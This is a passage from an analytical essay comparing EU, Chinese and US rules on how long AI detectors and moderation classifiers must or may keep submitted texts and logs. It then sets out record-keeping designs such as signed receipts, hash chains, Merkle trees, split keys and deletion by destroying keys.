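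It is less clear whether the rule on learning outcomes covers detectors. The Commission's draft limits the rule to assessments that count toward a grade or qualification, and defines evaluation as judging knowledge and skills against a standard. A detector judges who wrote the essay rather than what the student knows. However, its verdict can decide the grade just as a marking system's can, as Newby's zero shows, so a student could argue that the consequence should matter more than the method. The Commission's definition favours the vendor, but the draft is not binding.

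Vendors could lose this protection by combining products. If several AI components jointly influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system. A package that marks an essay, checks it for AI writing and proposes a single grade would probably be high-risk as a whole. Having a teacher approve the result would not by itself change that, since human involvement does not alter a system's purpose. Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

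Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications, which seems to include a detector sold to employers for rejecting AI-written cover letters. It also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, which could include a detector that a publisher uses to check its freelance writers. If these readings are right, an employer will have to keep the logs about a rejected cover letter for at least six months, while a university that fails a student over an essay will have no such duty.

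It is less certain whether Annex III covers police use. The annex includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, which could describe a tool that checks whether a recording is fake. But the Commission's 2021 proposal listed deepfake detection by police separately, and legislators removed that entry.

### Moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates moderation classifiers mainly by requiring platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. Article 17 requires a hosting service that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after the decision, and bars them from deciding those complaints by software alone.

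The DSA does not expressly require a platform to keep a removed post for those six months, but a platform that had deleted the post could hardly claim to have handled a complaint about it diligently, as Article 20 requires. A user whose complaint fails can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide. A platform that wants to defend its removals therefore has good reason to keep the posts for about nine months, and storage limitation should allow that.

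EU Regulation 2021/784, on terrorist content, is more direct. Under Article 6, a hosting service that removes terrorist material because of an official order or measures the regulation requires it to take must preserve that material for six months, partly so that courts and complaint handlers can review the removal. The duty does not cover material the service let through.

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers could in principle use these requests to get the posts that the public database of moderation decisions leaves out. But a platform can ask for a request to be amended if it does not have access to the data. A platform that keeps data only briefly can therefore lawfully respond that it no longer has it, because the DSA sets no general minimum retention period.

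### China's six-month rule

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content. Under Article 9, a provider can give a user content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

This rule covers generation, not detection. It lets the authorities trace an unlabelled fake to the customer who requested it, somewhat as a retrieval detector would. Article 6, however, makes social platforms operate detectors. They must check files for hidden labels, and if a file has none but shows other traces of AI generation, they must tell the public that it is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures do not give users who dispute that notice a right to the platform's evidence. China's Cybersecurity Law separately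 requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these logs record network operations and security events and need not contain the posts.

### Preservation duties in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's storage limits. Its clearest duty to keep inputs concerns child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, online services must report such material to a national clearing house once they know of it. Since 2024, they must preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days. Services may keep the contents longer to help reduce child exploitation, and must store them securely with limited staff access.

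A company has to preserve an image only if it reports it. If a classifier flags a family's beach photograph and a reviewer sees that it is harmless, the company has nothing to report and no duty to preserve it. The law also does not require companies to scan for child sexual abuse material. The duty therefore covers a small share of all inputs. A customer's zero-retention contract cannot remove it, which helps explain OpenAI's exception for flagged images.

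Police can also ask a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or court order, and can renew the request once for another 90 days. An organization that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence even before a court orders it to. This duty would have bound Adelphi once Newby's family threatened legal action, but it would not usually have bound Turnitin, because nobody was suing it.

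### Student records and copyright

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers American schools and universities that receive federal education funds. It protects education records, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. A detector report in a misconduct file fits this definition, and a copy of the essay that a vendor holds on the university's behalf probably does too.

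FERPA sets no general minimum or maximum period for keeping student records. Students can inspect their records, and the institution must arrange this within 45 days of a request. It must not destroy a record while a request to inspect it is outstanding. Students can also ask for a correction if a record is inaccurate or misleading, and can have a hearing if the institution refuses. The hearing cannot reopen a grade just because the student disagrees with it. A student who loses can add a statement, which the institution must keep for as long as it keeps the disputed record and must include whenever it discloses that record. If the disputed record is a detector score, anyone who receives it from the institution would also receive the student's reply. Vendors seldom offer anything similar for their private logs.

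Copyright law gives American students little help in getting their essays deleted. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), four high school students sued the company that then ran Turnitin for archiving their papers. A federal appeals court ruled that the archive was fair use because Turnitin used the papers to detect copying, a different purpose from the students' own, and because the archive did not harm any market for the papers. The ruling binds courts in only five states, including Virginia, but courts elsewhere can follow it.

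The decision allows archiving but does not require it. It concerned matching papers and came long before AI detectors, so it is unclear whether it covers training a detector on the same essays. Turnitin could argue that training, like matching, uses the text for a purpose unrelated to its expression. A student could reply that a detector learns from the way the essay is written, which is the expression that copyright protects.

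### Evidence for accuracy claims

The only American record-keeping minimum aimed specifically at a detector vendor comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the detector on academic writing, and that the detector was right only 53% of the time in independent tests on general-purpose content. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep the evidence it relies on.

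Under the FTC's order, Workado needs its test texts, their true origin, the scores and the version it tested. The order does not require it to keep what customers submit, which would be poor evidence without true labels. A vendor can keep the test records indefinitely without storing any student essays. The order binds only Workado, but the FTC expects every advertiser to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, so other vendors would be wise to keep the same records.

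### When a minimum meets a maximum

Most apparent conflicts between these rules disappear once an operator sets a separate period for each part of its log. If a set of rules imposes minimum periods $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and maximum periods $M_1, M_2, \dots$ on one part, the period $R$ that the operator chooses must satisfy

$$\max(m_1, m_2, \dots) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(M_1, M_2, \dots).$$

The difficulty is that the minimums are usually numbers, such as six months, and the European maximums are usually a judgement about necessity.

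In 2028, when the AI Act's logging duty should apply, an employer in Germany that uses a detector on cover letters would have to keep the log for at least six months. It could justify keeping the letter itself for about five months, perhaps slightly longer to allow for late delivery, because a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination normally has two months to claim compensation and another three to sue. If the log holds only the time, version, score and a reference number, the employer can delete the letter in month five or six and keep the log. If the software copies the whole letter into the log, the six-month minimum arguably covers the letter too, creating an avoidable conflict with the shorter period. Data protection law takes precedence over the Act in such a case, but the employer would have to work out to what extent.

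An operator can also break the law by deleting too early. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), the City of Rotterdam kept residents' basic data for a long time but after a year deleted its records of who had received that data. The Court of Justice held, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would have been an excessive burden. Residents needed those records to check whether the city had handled their data properly.

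The same reasoning could apply to an operator that keeps a damaging score for years after deleting the text behind it, as Anthropic's published limits for flagged chats allow. No court appears to have decided this, and the operator would have a good privacy argument for deleting the text.

### One essay in California and in Germany

Suppose a student at a public university in California and another at a public university in Germany hand in the same essay on 7 December 2026. Each instructor runs it through the same outside vendor's text classifier, which returns a score of 100%, and each university gives the essay a zero on 15 January 2027.

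SB 1000 does not help the California student, because her essay is text. FERPA governs the records, but she has to ask to inspect them. If she asks on 20 January, the university must give her access by 6 March and cannot destroy the records in the meantime. It must also preserve them once it expects a lawsuit. Otherwise, federal law lets it keep or delete the essay, subject to its own records policy. The vendor can archive the essay if its contract allows, but FERPA limits its use of identifiable records to the purpose the university shared them for.

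Stricter rules would apply in two slightly different cases. If the student had submitted a portrait and the instructor had checked it with an AI company's own tool, SB 1000 would require the company to delete the portrait once it no longer strictly needed it. If the student attended a public school, the state's education code would require the vendor to certify in its contract that it will not keep pupils' records after the contract ends.

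The German university, by contrast, needs a reason to hold the essay at all, and it has one until the zero is final. The student generally has a month to challenge the decision, until 15 February 2027, or a year if the university did not properly explain how. The university generally has to prove cheating, and a court can order it to produce its file, so deleting the essay before the decision is final would damage its case and probably breach its duties. After that, it must delete the essay unless state law or its exam rules require longer storage.

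The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply in December 2026, and the Commission's draft suggests it will never apply to an ordinary essay check. The vendor can hold the essay only on the university's instructions. Training the detector on the essay would need a separate legal basis. If the vendor relied on the German copyright exception for text and data mining, it would have to delete its copies when it no longer needed them for that purpose.

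| Part of the record | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Essay held by the university | Must keep during an inspection request or expected lawsuit; otherwise may | Must keep while the student can challenge the zero; must then delete unless other rules apply |
| Essay held by the vendor | May keep if the contract allows | May keep only on the university's instructions |
| Score and report | As for the essay | As for the essay, though the final decision itself may stay on file |
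| Sentence scores, version and threshold | May keep | May keep, and should if the university relied heavily on the score |
| Identifiable essay used to train the detector | Must not, unless it serves the purpose for which the university shared it | Must not without a separate legal basis |

No rule in either place expressly requires the vendor to record which version of the classifier produced the 100%. If the vendor did not record this, both students could obtain everything the law entitles them to and still be unable to find out whether repeating the check would give the same result.

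## Ways to keep less and still be accountable

The vendor could have given both students a short signed record of the check and deleted their essays the same day. The students could then still have tested their 100% scores. Other designs store a small sample of inputs, or store them all and limit who can open them.

### Signed receipts

When the instructor uploads an essay, the vendor's software computes its fingerprint and score. It writes both to a small file with the detector version, the threshold, the sentence scores and the time, and signs the file with a private key that only the vendor has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered even one digit. The vendor sends this receipt to the university and deletes the essay. The university passes the receipt to the student.

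Suppose the student contests her zero in February. She brings the receipt and her own copy of the essay to the hearing. The panel computes the essay's fingerprint, compares it with the one in the receipt and checks the signature. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the vendor can't deny that it gave this score to this text, and the university can't claim a higher one. The panel can then ask the vendor to rerun the essay on the detector version named in the receipt, although neither the receipt nor the rerun shows who wrote the essay.

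The receipt is of little use without the text. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) explains that a valid signature on an audit record shows only that the fingerprint is genuine, and someone still has to recompute the fingerprint from the full content. A student who has lost her file therefore depends on the university's copy. She also depends on the university for the receipt, because the instructor submitted the essay and the vendor may not know how to reach her. The vendor's contract could require universities to attach the receipt to any notice of accusation.

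Receipts take little time to produce. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision of a simple rule-based filter and stores no prompts. On one computer, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds if the program returned the receipt before the record had reached the disk, and 16 milliseconds if it waited. Waiting cut the rate from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A detector that checks a million texts a day averages 12 a second, so it could wait. A large platform that scores every post might not be able to, and its users would then get receipts for records that a crash could erase, though Beshane's receipts mark such records as not yet durable.

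People forward screenshots more often than signature files. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a QR-code receipt that stayed verifiable in 94% of tests across forwarding channels. The receipt is signed with a secret that the issuer keeps, so a hearing panel would have to ask the issuer to verify it. A public-key signature is better for an accused student because the panel can check it without the issuer's help.

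### Short texts and small edits

A fingerprint can't be turned back into the text, but anyone can guess the text and check whether its fingerprint matches. In a 2012 post on the FTC's technology blog, Ed Felten, then its chief technologist, explained this with Social Security numbers. Only a billion are possible, so a laptop can fingerprint all of them in minutes and find the match. The FTC has since repeated the warning for email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which detector logs often contain.

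Chat messages can be just as easy to guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ possible three-word messages, and a machine that tries a billion a second gets through them all in about 17 minutes. Nobody can guess a whole essay this way, but a classmate with a copy could fingerprint it and find the matching entry, with its score, in a leaked log.

The operator can prevent both attacks by mixing in something the attacker doesn't know. Let $H$ be the fingerprint function, $x$ the text and $\|$ the joining of two strings. The operator can use one secret key $K$ for every check, or draw a new random value $\rho$ each time:

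$$h = H_K(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = H(\rho \,\|\, x).$$

If a detector fingerprints every text with the same secret key, identical texts get identical fingerprints. A platform can then notice that 200 accounts have posted the same message, even after deleting it. But anyone who steals both the key and the log can guess texts and check them against the log, and a hearing panel needs the operator's help to confirm a match.

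If the operator uses a new random value $\rho$ for each check, it can put $\rho$ in the receipt and delete its own copy. After that, only someone with the receipt can connect the fingerprint to the essay. This might also ease the uncertainty in California over fingerprints of portraits, since a copy of the picture alone would no longer be enough to find a match. But the operator can no longer spot repeated texts.

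The random value doesn't protect the text if the operator stores it next to the fingerprint, because an attacker can then include it in every guess. The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, gives similar advice in its guidelines on blockchains. It recommends using a keyed fingerprint or one with a long random value, and storing the secret key or value elsewhere. The board still treats the fingerprint as personal data, but expects that nobody should be able to link it to the text once the operator has deleted the secret, provided that the secret never leaked and the method remains secure.

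If the student corrects even one comma, the essay's fingerprint changes completely, so the panel can't tell from it whether the student fixed a comma or rewrote the essay. Even opening the file may change the fingerprint, because some word processors save a new date inside it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes taking two fingerprints, one of the original file and one of the text after software has stripped out formatting, metadata and hidden characters. If a student re-saved an essay, the text would still match its fingerprint even though the file would not. The software also has to record what it removed, since an essay might contain hidden white text that affected the score. Correcting a comma would break both matches, so students need to keep the version they handed in.

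An operator could still match a text after small edits by storing its embedding, the list of numbers that a retrieval detector uses to find similar passages. But *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) points out that someone can recover much of a text from its embedding. Storing embeddings is therefore closer to storing the essays than to storing fingerprints.

### Keeping old versions of the detector

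To rerun an old check, the vendor has to archive the model file, the software around it, the threshold and any settings customers can change. Turnitin released about four versions of its English detector between August 2025 and October 2026, so an archive covering a year of appeals would be small. Most of the work is keeping old software running on new machines, where tiny numerical differences can also push a borderline sentence across the threshold.

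A vendor could quietly run a different version of its detector during an appeal. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI providers, has each provider publish a fingerprint of its model when it launches the service, which ties the provider to that model without revealing it. If a detector vendor did the same for every release, an auditor with access to the archived model file could confirm that it was the version in use on the day of the check.

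Some operators can't archive the detector they use. A university that asks a general-purpose chatbot to judge essays depends on an AI lab, which can retire the model at any time. Systems built on language models can also return different outputs for the same input, according to Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* (2026). An operator could reduce this variation with fixed settings, or run each check several times and record all the scores.

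An archive can also replace some stored inputs when an operator investigates drift. In the earlier example, where the share of flagged texts rose from 8% to 12%, the operator could run the old version on June's texts instead of the new version on January's, and so would not need to keep January's texts. If the old version flags 10.5% of June's texts, the new version accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the rise and the change in the texts for the other 2.5.

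### Sampling, early deletion and appeals

An operator needs a random sample of texts to measure its errors, and receipts don't provide one. At each check, the operator draws a random number and keeps the text if the number falls below a cut-off. It deletes the other texts as soon as people no longer need them for an appeal.

Suppose a platform checks a million posts a day and removes 20,000 of them. It keeps removed posts for 180 days, which covers the EU's six-month window for complaints, and a random 5,000 of each day's other posts for 90 days. Users appeal 400 removals a day, and the platform keeps those posts for another 90 days while an outside body reviews them. It then holds about 4.1 million posts at any time, compared with 270 million if it kept everything for nine months.

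Paul and Nandy's compliance software includes sampled review as one form of human oversight, with the sampling rate set to detect a deviation of a chosen size at a chosen level of confidence. The same calculation gives the sample sizes needed to measure a detector's error rates and drift.

An operator that chooses its own sample could leave out embarrassing cases. *IMMACULATE* prevents similar cheating by having auditors send ordinary-looking requests and identify themselves only after they have the answer, so the provider can't know in advance which requests will be audited. A platform could publish a commitment to the day's log, wait for an outside party to announce a random number, and use that number to pick the sample. Anyone could then work out which entries belong in the sample, but the platform would have to hold every post until the end of the day.

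Keeping appealed cases longer makes sense for handling the appeals, but the operator can't use those cases to estimate error rates. In the worked example, 9,000 of the detector's 89,000 flags (10.1%) were wrong. If 20% of the wrongly flagged people and 2% of the rightly flagged people appeal, the operator keeps 1,800 wrong flags and 1,600 correct ones, so 53% of the flags in its long-term store are wrong.

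It can't fix this with weights, as it can with a planned sample, because it doesn't know how likely each kind of person is to appeal. That likelihood also changes. If a student union advertises the right to appeal and 40% of the wrongly flagged students use it, wrong flags rise to 69% of the store, even though the detector hasn't changed. And like teachers' complaints to Turnitin, appeals reveal almost no misses.

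Appeals may also under-represent the people the detector wrongly flags most often. Newby's parents could pay a lawyer, but a student on a visa who writes in a second language may be more likely to get a false flag and less willing to fight it. An operator should therefore label every stored text with the reason for keeping it, and calculate error rates only from the random sample. Appealed cases are still worth reading because they can reveal a type of mistake the operator hadn't thought to look for.

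### Tamper-evident logs

A receipt protects the person who holds it. An auditor who wants to trust the whole log needs some assurance that the operator hasn't rewritten it. The oldest method is a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash and the new record. In the notation of *Mandato* (2026), a system that logs the actions of AI agents, the hash of record $r_i$ is

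$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).$$

If the operator changes record 5, $h_5$ and every later hash change. The records can consist of fingerprints, scores and versions, so the chain needn't contain any submitted text.

The operator could still change record 5 and recompute everything after it within seconds, or cut off the end of the log. The chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, detects changed or reordered entries but accepts a shortened log or even an empty one. Someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash for comparison.

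*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes such hashes on a blockchain. In tests on simulated logs, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to keep two conflicting histories, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that size, a detector running a million checks a day would produce 187 gigabytes of logs a year.

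Publishing one hash for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $8,400 a year for this detector. That is about a quarter of a cent per hash, so publishing one an hour would cost roughly $20 a year. The operator would then have up to an hour to alter entries unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when two sides haven't agreed on a neutral party beforehand. A university and its detector vendor already have a contract, so they could name a time-stamping service in it.

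A chain is awkward for a student who wants to confirm that her own entry is in the log, since she would need all the entries after it. A Merkle tree solves this. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, it gives the student the neighbouring hash at each level, and she computes her way up to the root. The number of hashes she needs is

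$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

which for a million entries is 20, or 640 bytes. She learns nothing useful about the other entries if their fingerprints include a random value. In Beshane's prototype, building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took about 4 microseconds. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

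The largest deployed system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which since 2013 has recorded the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues free certificates, also runs some of the logs. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's original logs was approaching seven figures, mainly because they kept their data in large databases. The newer design stores each log as plain files. McPherrin (2025) reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a single server could handle the writing for each log, and that the design's inventor estimated the cost of running his own at about $10,000 a year. The organisation now runs only logs of the newer design.

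Tamper-evident logging is also getting faster. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) redesigned a system for logging activity on computers and made it two to ten times faster in realistic use. Computing time no longer seems a good reason for a detector vendor to refuse to keep such a log. But unlike certificates, detector records aren't public, so a vendor could publish its log's root hashes but not the entries.

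### Checks that never reach the log

Both the chain and the tree protect only what the operator has logged. If the operator runs a check without logging it, every hash will still match. A log can also preserve a wrong score intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't try to ensure that the log is complete, and the EU's database of moderation decisions has the same gap. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that platforms fully control what they submit to the database and can leave actions out.

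Counting helps a little. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft technical standard, would have an AI system log each request before its safety check begins, and then log exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. A detector's operator could log attempts in the same way and require

$$\text{checks started} = \text{flagged} + \text{passed} + \text{errors}.$$

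If the log has a million starts but only 999,990 outcomes, an auditor can ask about the other ten. But if the operator deletes a start and its outcome together, the counts still match, and the deletion can go unnoticed unless the operator had already committed to the log. Neither the counts nor a commitment would reveal a start that was never logged, as Kamimura acknowledges.

Kamimura's draft also stores a plain hash of each prompt, so someone with the log could recover short prompts by hashing guesses and comparing the results. The draft lists access controls, query limits and short retention periods as remedies, but these don't help once somebody has copied the log. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no court or regulator has accepted a record in this format.

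Outsiders can also look for missing entries. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for checking tests of AI agents, issues tickets before the work comes in, so that an auditor can compare the tickets with the results. A university could number its submissions and ask the vendor for a receipt for each one. An auditor could also submit its own texts under ordinary accounts and later ask for their log entries. If the operator leaves out 1% of checks at random, 300 texts give a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. This method would probably not catch an operator that hides only particular cases.

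Web browsers generally reject any certificate that comes without proof that a log has accepted it. A university could likewise refuse to hear a misconduct case based on a detector score unless the accuser supplied a receipt for the check and proof that the log includes it. This rule wouldn't work for a platform's moderation classifier, because the platform acts on its own verdicts and nobody else can refuse them.

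### Splitting the key

Some operators will need to keep full texts, for example to look for misuse across many requests. They can encrypt the texts and divide the key so that no single party can open them. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To share a secret number $s$ among three parties so that any two can recover it, the operator picks a random number $a$ and a prime $p$ and gives party $j$ the share

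$$y_j = s + a\,j \pmod p.$$

With $s = 42$, $a = 17$ and $p = 101$, the shares are 59, 76 and 93. Parties 1 and 2 can subtract 59 from 76 to get 17, and then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. A party with only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is consistent with that share.

A detector could encrypt the essays it logs and split the key among the vendor, a student ombudsman and an outside auditor, so that any two of them could decrypt an essay together. The vendor's staff could then no longer browse essays alone, and the auditor and ombudsman could open a disputed one even if the vendor objected. However, the operator sees each text when it scores it, so the scheme works only if the operator deletes its unencrypted copy. Two holders can also collude, and three organisations are slow to act in an emergency.

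*ClaimReceipt* comes close to this arrangement, with separate signing roles and encrypted evidence that only the auditor can open, though its live trial covered just 15 test profiles. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each entry from a single batch key. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three entries in a batch of a thousand, and the auditor can't work out the others. But if a court compels the operator to hand over the batch key, the court can read all thousand entries. Splitting the batch key among several holders wouldn't prevent this, since a court can order each holder within its jurisdiction to cooperate, but the operator could no longer comply without the other holders knowing.

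### Deleting by destroying keys

An operator that encrypts each text with a separate key can delete the text by destroying the key. This makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones on backup tapes, unless somebody stored an unencrypted copy. The method also fits well with a hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* clears encrypted contents when their retention period ends but leaves the rows in place, so the chain stays intact. The EDPB cautions that encrypted data remain personal data, and that the text can still be read after the key is destroyed if somebody has already copied the key or later breaks the encryption.

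Ameur and colleagues tested whether deletion works in AI assistants that write notes about their users. They planted 71 secrets in conversations, had the assistant write its notes, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of the 71. When each message had its own key and the system destroyed those keys, the attacker still recovered 67, because the assistant had copied the secrets into summaries that had their own keys.

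Detector operators also create records that can outlast a deleted message, such as a moderator's note that quotes it or an engineer's spreadsheet of odd scores. Ameur and colleagues solve this problem for model-written summaries by computing each summary's encryption key from the keys of everything the model had read when it wrote the summary. Destroying one message's key then makes every summary that drew on that message unreadable. In their test, the attacker recovered nothing.

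The price is that a lot of innocent material goes too. If users ask to delete a random share $p$ of messages, a summary based on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

When users deleted 1% of messages, 73.0% of the notes became unreadable if the model had summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% did if it had summarised four messages at a time. At the same deletion rate, a monthly report based on 100 flagged chats would have about a 37% chance of staying readable. An operator would do better to put only counts in such reports, not details from the chats.

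No cryptographic method can show that the operator destroyed the last copy of a key. If the operator trained the detector on the text, linking keys can't remove what it learned. They also can't stop the destruction of evidence in an open case, so an accused student would need the university to place a hold on the key, just as she would need the university to keep the essay.

### Review inside protected hardware

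The remote attestation that OpenAI's engineers have discussed relies on processors that can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor signs a statement of which program it loaded, and an outsider checks that statement against a list of approved programs.

Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications would also work for essays. Software outside the sealed area fingerprints the application. The processor loads the scoring model and its instructions, then signs a fingerprint of both. The model scores the application, and the program signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the score and a time stamp from an outside authority. An applicant who appeals can have an independent body confirm that the agency used the approved model on the unaltered application and didn't change the score afterwards. Unlike a vendor's ordinary receipt, this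 bundle doesn't rely on the vendor to report the model version correctly.

The same method can cover a moderation classifier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record showing that a particular monitoring model gave a particular verdict on a particular output, without revealing the private inputs. An operator could also use sealed review on stored texts by encrypting its random sample, allowing only one approved program to open it, and having that program compare two detector versions and report only the totals. Employees could then notice drift without reading any texts, but moderators would still have to read and label posts to measure errors. Review systems such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already issue alerts without the text, and attestation would let outsiders confirm which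 program had read it.

Bicakci says the hardware can show which program ran, but not whether a score is fair or correct. Someone independent still has to read the program and check that it doesn't leak the text. Bicakci would also prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved versions, since an agency that keeps its own list could approve anything. The method depends on the chip maker's keys and on the chip having no undiscovered flaws. Bicakci gives no measured costs.

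Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs, would remove the need to trust the chip. Bicakci considers them to require far too much computation for large language models. They may become practical sooner for small essay classifiers, but published claims call for some caution. An earlier version of the receipt system advertised such proofs, but its released code failed to reproduce the reported performance, and Beshane later rebuilt the system.

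### Which design serves which purpose

Each row of the table assumes that the operator uses only that design and keeps nothing else.

| Design | Rechecking a verdict | Measuring errors | Noticing drift | Finding misuse across requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Yes, if the person has the exact text and the vendor can run the old version | No | No, unless the operator keeps copies of the scores | No |
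| Archived detector versions | Yes, if someone else has the text and the original score | No | Separates the effect of a new version from a change in the texts | No |
| Random sample of texts | Only for the few sampled | Yes, if someone can label the texts | Yes | Rarely, because related requests seldom fall in the same sample |
| Longer storage for appealed cases | Yes, for people who appeal | No, because wrong flags are over-represented and misses are absent | No, because appeal rates change too | No |
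| Tamper-evident log without texts | Confirms the original score and version | No | Yes, in the scores, but not the cause | Only through counts, times and repeated texts |
| All texts, with a split key | Yes, if enough key holders agree | Yes, if someone can label the texts | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| All texts, with keys destroyed on a deadline | Until the deadline | Until the deadline, if someone can label the texts | Until the deadline | Within the retention period |
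| Encrypted texts reviewed in protected hardware | Yes, without staff reading the text | Only if software can supply the labels | Yes | Yes, if the program can read all the related requests |
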